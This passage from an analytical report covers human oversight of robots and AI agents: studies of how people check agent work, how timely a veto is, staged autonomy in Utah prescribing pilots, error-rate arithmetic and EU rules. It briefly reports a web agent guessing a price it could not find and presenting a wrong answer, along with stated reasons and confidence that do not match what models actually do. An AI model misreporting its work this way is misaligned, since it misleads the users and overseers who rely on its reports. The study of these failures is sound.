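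But the same explanation can make people less inclined to check. If a person finds it so fluent that they believe only one trip in 50 is a mistake, checking seems to save just 2.4 seconds per trip on average, and opening the refrigerator no longer seems worthwhile.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, directly tested ways to make checking easier. They studied an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. It normally recorded its work as a long list of actions, summaries and screenshots. In a first study of 12 people, ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question were wrong. In six attempts the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

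The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found 39% of errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who wrongly accepted an answer often wrote that the process seemed reasonable, and orderly steps can look convincing even when one contains a false price.

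For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary one. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy was not meaningfully different, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one.

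People checked answers more quickly with the new interface, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The new interface displayed a green tick whenever the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. The study was small, and people could search the web themselves with either interface, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

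What people check may matter more than how long checking takes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs. People readily noticed faults that caused visible failures. When a faulty program passed the automatic checks, they often missed the fault but felt highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not reveal the fault, and others misread evidence that revealed it.

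In earlier interviews with the same researchers, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the agent had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Asking people how much they trust a system may not reveal that they have stopped checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they checked them.

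Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts should test AI systems' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations, because explanations produced afterwards often don't reflect how the system reached its output. Many such tests of a robot need no explanation. For example, a scanner can confirm that the box in the gripper has the right label. An explanation is more useful when no sensor can show whether the robot is right, such as when it leaves a corridor because it expects a crowd.

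### Making explanations easier to doubt

Stated uncertainty has the best evidence from robots, which comes from the scouting experiment. Stating uncertainty helps people catch mistakes only if the robot is less certain when it is wrong. The scouting robot calculated its confidence from its sensors, whereas a language model can write "I am 95% sure" without any such calculation. Palod and his co-authors cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that language models were often overconfident when asked how sure they were. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were right.

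A robot that states its doubts more specifically shows people where it needs help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm names the part of its task it is unsure about, such as how far to keep a mug from a laptop, and asks a person to demonstrate. The experiment compares this approach with a plain request and with letting people watch the robot's attempt first. It tests how well people correct a robot that has already detected that it needs help, so it doesn't address mistakes the robot makes confidently.

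Giving reasons for and against an action is another way to make doubt visible. In the exam study, arguments for and against an answer were the only explanations that clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A household robot could say, "The pantry probably has a drink, but I could not see behind the milk in the refrigerator." The user would then know where to look. This approach needs a larger test because acceptance of wrong answers fell by only seven points, and a weak argument against a good action could cause needless stops.

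Showing people that parts of a system disagree is less reliable. Some participants in the used-car study saw the overall advice along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Disagreement between the verdicts did not change people's decisions, but agreement made them follow the advice more, even though the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time in both cases. Overall, people who saw the separate verdicts rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not. The researchers suggest showing the verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability. Similarly, when a robot's camera and microphone agree, its supervisor might become more confident in it than the agreement justifies.

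Contradictions within an explanation may be easier to use. Palod and his co-authors report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies in the explanations made them rely less on wrong ones. This suggests that designers should not remove contradictions from a robot's explanation to make it read better. If the robot writes that the corridor is clear and then that it is waiting for people to pass, the contradiction is a useful warning.

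The most direct remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement first. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing, because they make people think about the evidence before accepting an answer. Mishra and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but demands more effort. It may also make people reject more good advice. Palod and his co-authors cite a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which several remedies for language models reduced overreliance but did not improve people's overall ability to rely on the right answers. The equivalent in the invented example would be the nurse stopping 30 bad actions again instead of 22, but also making 57 more needless stops.

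That extra effort is worthwhile for some actions. A nurse could choose the right medicine from the patient's chart before seeing which box the robot has picked, then check again if the two differ. Choosing every turn for a robot trolley in the same way would take more work than pushing it by hand, and in a moving car there would be no time.

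## Using explanations to decide how much autonomy to grant

People can use a robot's explanation to approve or veto the action it describes, or they can record it and use the record later to judge whether the robot may act with less supervision. An explanation used for approval has to arrive early enough, and be short enough, for someone to read it before the robot acts. Speed matters less for recorded explanations, but somebody has to test whether they are true.

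### How much time a veto needs

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h when it displays a 12-word sentence about what it will do next. If the passenger takes 3 seconds to read the sentence and 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels

(50 / 3.6) × (3 + 1.5) = 62.5 metres

before the passenger does anything. Braking hard on a dry road takes roughly another 14 metres. The reading and reaction times are assumptions, and optimistic ones, because the passenger has to be looking at the screen already and then has to look at the road to judge whether the reason makes sense. A two-word message such as "approaching pedestrians" would cut the distance before the passenger reacts to about 28 metres, but it gives the passenger less to judge.

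Planned manoeuvres can leave a passenger enough time to veto them. The car in the Michigan simulator gave its reasons seven seconds before it acted, which would leave 2.5 seconds to spare for a passenger who takes 4.5 seconds to react. Alpamayo's planned path covers only 6.4 seconds, so the car would have driven most of it by the time the same passenger reacted, with 1.9 seconds left to veto.

Some dangers develop faster than a person can read and react to a warning. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds into the video. Someone who began reading a 12-word warning when the video started would react a second too late.

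A robot can explain a decision in advance if the decision comes up several seconds before it must act, or if it can safely wait. This includes choosing a route, changing lanes well before an exit and picking a box of medicine, but not braking for a child who runs into the road, catching a falling cup or adjusting a grip. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second travels only 4.5 metres while a nurse reads the explanation and reacts. More importantly, it can usually stop and wait for the nurse's answer.

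Those fast decisions need safety functions that work without anyone's approval. Google DeepMind's models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and should then stop work, but the company warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A veto also doesn't help when the robot misses a danger, because the robot announces nothing for a person to veto. A car could report every few seconds that it intends to carry on, but passengers would soon stop reading the reports.

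When a decision is too fast to veto, people can ask about it beforehand. An inspector could ask a parked car what it would do if a child ran out from behind a van, much as the inspector in Luckcuck and colleagues' example questions the rover about a waypoint. The answer would go on record, and engineers could then test it in simulation or with a dummy on a track.

### When people approve too many actions

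A nurse who takes 4.5 seconds to review each of 1,000 proposed actions spends an hour and a quarter on them. The quality of those approvals is a bigger worry than the time. People often accept wrong actions even when they aren't tired, and people watching for rare events tend to miss more of them the longer they watch, a long-established effect called the vigilance decrement.

There is less evidence about how people approve the actions of robots and software agents. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, users of coding agents said they checked less once an agent had been doing well, but interviews can't measure how many more mistakes people let through. Most of the experiments on oversight are too short to measure this either. The plan study gave each person six tasks and the scouting missions covered 24 buildings, while a nurse might exceed those totals in a morning.

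The European Union has acted on the concern anyway. Its Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and work at a pace the machine sets. A robot that asks for approval every few seconds all day would fit badly with both rules.

Fading attention also distorts the record of corrections. Suppose 20 of a robot's 1,000 actions are bad. An alert nurse stops 16 of them, and a tired one stops 8. Anyone who looked only at the number of corrections would conclude that the robot's error rate had halved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem in their scheme, where a falling correction rate counts towards promotion.

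A hospital could measure how many bad proposals a nurse catches by occasionally inserting one that the software would block if the nurse approved it. If the nurse catches 10 of 25 inserted proposals, they are probably catching about 40% of the real ones too, so if they corrected eight real proposals, about 20 were probably bad. The hospital could also insert a correct action with an obviously false reason, such as a trip to the pharmacy "because the patient ordered lunch". A nurse who approves it without comment is probably not reading the reasons, in which case their approvals are not evidence that the explanations are sound.

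### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is trying staged autonomy with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The system is software, but its stages would suit many robots. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes how the state lets the company Nolla Health reduce supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

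An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

Both pilots also limit what the AI may do. Nolla's system chooses from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctronic's cannot issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The robot equivalent would be a trolley that may carry linen unsupervised but still needs approval to carry medicine.

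Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that the board wanted the renewal pilot to end despite these limits. State officials replied in April 2026 that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and consult practising specialists.

Reviewing decisions afterwards works best when people can undo the mistakes. A physician who learns the next day that an acne cream was unsuitable can contact the patient and change it. But if a robot knocks someone over, a later review can't undo the injury, so a robot that could injure people would need a longer first stage, or a physical limit on its speed and force.

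The weekly sample can miss errors for weeks. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. The chance that the sample contains a wrong one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. On average, five or six weeks would pass before the physician saw an error, and about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then.

### What an error-free record proves

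Suppose the AI makes no mistakes with its first 100 patients. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest error rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

where n is the number of cases. The table applies this to the stages of the two Utah pilots.

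| Cases without an error | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Even if the first stage of the acne pilot had no errors, there could still be 12 errors among the next 400 patients, which is a good reason to keep reviewing their cases. To show that a robot causes a serious accident on fewer than one trip in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 trips without one.

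By the same arithmetic, Eide and Holt's proposal for care homes looks lenient. They would promote a robot after 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention. A robot with one intervention in 400 hours could still need 1.2 per 100 hours in the long run, nearly five times their limit of 0.25. Even with no interventions, a robot would need about 1,200 hours to show at 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

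These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half, the true error rate could still be about 6% after 100 cases with no reported errors.

Cases are less likely to be independent for robots than for prescriptions. A hospital robot that makes 100 trips may drive the same ten routes ten times each. If it always behaves the same way on the same route, the hospital has observed only ten independent cases, and an error rate of 26% on new routes remains possible.

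### What a tested explanation adds

A robot can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and counting its errors will not reveal this. The Motional car stopped safely for a cyclist whom its planner had ignored. Suppose hospital porters move beds through a corridor every afternoon, and a robot always takes another route at that time. It says "There are beds in the corridor," but it has actually learned to avoid the corridor after noon.

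A robot that fails only when the porters change their schedule, say on one trip in 200, has a 61% chance of completing 100 trips without an error. If the robot explains that it takes the long way round because of beds, a tester can clear the beds one afternoon and send it out. If it still takes the long way round and mentions beds that are not there, a single trip has exposed the fault. Without the explanation, the tester would have to guess whether the robot was responding to beds, people, noise, light or the time.

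An explanation only suggests what to test, as in the Motional car's road tests, and the evidence for granting autonomy comes from the test results. An untested explanation is a much weaker reason to grant autonomy, since the driving studies found models whose stated reasons barely affected their trajectories.

Testing a robot's stated reasons would change which trips count in its favour. A correct trip should count against granting more autonomy if the stated reason fails its test, even though an ordinary record would list the trip as a success. A wrong trip with a faithful reason may be easier to forgive, because an engineer can use the reason to find what to fix.

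The same statistical limits apply to explanations, however. A robot that passes 30 independent tests of its reasons could still fail nearly one in ten such tests in the long run. These tests also take more work than watching ordinary trips, so a hospital would have to choose carefully what to test. The best candidates are decisions that could cause serious harm and reasons the robot gives often.

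### Why new conditions weaken the record

The error-rate calculation holds only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a robot never fails in familiar situations but fails in 20% of unfamiliar ones. At the trial site, 1% of situations are unfamiliar, so its overall error rate is 0.2% and it has an 82% chance of completing 100 trips without failing. In a new building where 30% of situations are unfamiliar, its error rate is 6%.

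Knowing the robot's reasons helps people anticipate some of the problems it may have in a new building. If tests have shown that it recognises blocked corridors by the beds in them, a manager can ask whether other things block corridors in the new building.

But the link between reasons and actions can change with the conditions. OpenREAD, one of the driving models in the earlier tests, followed false text only when researchers hid its camera images. A robot's stated reasons might likewise guide its actions in a bright corridor but not in a dark one. New software can also change the link. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design but responded quite differently to false reasons.

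It would therefore make sense to move a robot back a stage after a change of site or a major update, and to repeat both its ordinary trips and the tests of its explanations. Eide and Holt's site-specific permissions already do part of this.

### Success rates and descriptions of failure

People deciding whether to let a robot work unsupervised could also look at how often it succeeds and how it fails. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people without robotics training use this information. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged robot arms on 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door.

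Before each task, participants saw some combination of four facts, or none of them:

- the robot's estimate of its chance of success,
- its estimate of how it would most likely fail,
- its actual success rate on a similar task, and
- a description of an actual failure on a similar task.

They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, which the researchers chose at random according to the robot's real success rate.

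High success rates made people more comfortable with having the robot do the task at home and more willing to trust it to work alone. Descriptions of failures had neither effect, although 63% of participants found the robot's estimates of how it would fail useful, and 71% found descriptions of its actual failures useful. Describing failures may still help people prepare. Someone who learns that a robot may drop a vase should not feel more comfortable, but may stand close enough to catch it. The study did not measure whether people prepared better.

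Only the robot's estimate of its own success significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who predicted success every time would have done about as well or slightly better. The scoring may partly explain this modest result. Sheidlower and colleagues counted people as expecting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot, rather than asking them for a prediction. Anyone who answered "neutral" counted as expecting failure.

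People also seemed to treat a fairly good robot as a reliable one. When they were most confident, the robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, so it would fail about one time in four. The study's estimates were more accurate than a real robot's might be, because the researchers took them from actual results and presented them as the robot's own.

In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Some asked about damage, including what a dropped can would do to a ceramic floor. A success rate doesn't show how much damage a failure would do, because a harmless miss and a broken floor both count as the same failure.

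The researchers deliberately described the failures without suggesting a cause, so the descriptions were not explanations in the principle's sense. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations would have helped people more than success rates did. A success rate shows how often a robot fails in conditions like those of the trial, and a description of failures shows what it might break. A tested explanation helps people work out where else it might fail. If a manager had to do without one of these, it should probably be the explanation, because a robot that drops one vase in four needs supervision whatever its reasons are.

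### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, is the most detailed on the subject. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says the standard was written partly because investigators had been able to learn from data recorders what went wrong in accidents but not why.

The draft standard IEEE P7001, as described by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, a robot reaches level 1 with a manual and level 2 with an interactive one. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?" For investigators, level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. The draft also requires the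 information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the robot's behaviour, which comes close to requiring faithful explanations.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot that has a good manual but cannot explain itself could qualify. Designers choose higher levels according to the risks. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues decide that a hospital cleaning robot does not need to answer "why" questions because it has so few behaviours. They also warn that explanations can make people overconfident. The draft's levels measure transparency and do not determine how much autonomy a robot may have.

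Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover their abilities and limits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight has to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a more autonomous system may need stronger oversight. Neither article makes good explanations a basis for granting a system more autonomy.

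Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law signed in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars, where these articles do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This spares manufacturers a second set of technical obligations, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out. Medical devices stay under the Act, so a surgical robot and a robotic hospital trolley could fall under different rules.

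Of these rules, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to imposing a duty to explain. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must give operators an understandable account of the actions it plans, for example "what it is going to do and why". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that this date has not moved.

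The regulation requires an explanation that includes the reason before the robot acts, as the principle demands. Manufacturers must meet this requirement before they can sell the machine, so in a sense some robots will have to explain themselves before they can work at all. But the regulation sets no test of whether the stated reason is true, and it does not provide for less supervision of machines with a good record of explanations.

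The regulation also requires these machines to record data on the safety decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. Manufacturers keep this data only to prove to an authority that the machine complies, so a hospital that wanted to compare a robot's reasons with its actions would need its own record.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also sets a minimum level of supervision, which applies no matter how many accurate explanations a machine has given. Where relevant, these machines must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to safety. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, because the machine must send an alert when it needs intervention.

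None of these rules makes a robot's autonomy depend on how accurate its past explanations have proved. The Commission could consider such a link when it writes the new requirements for machinery, but it only has to reflect the AI Act's existing requirements, which do not include one.
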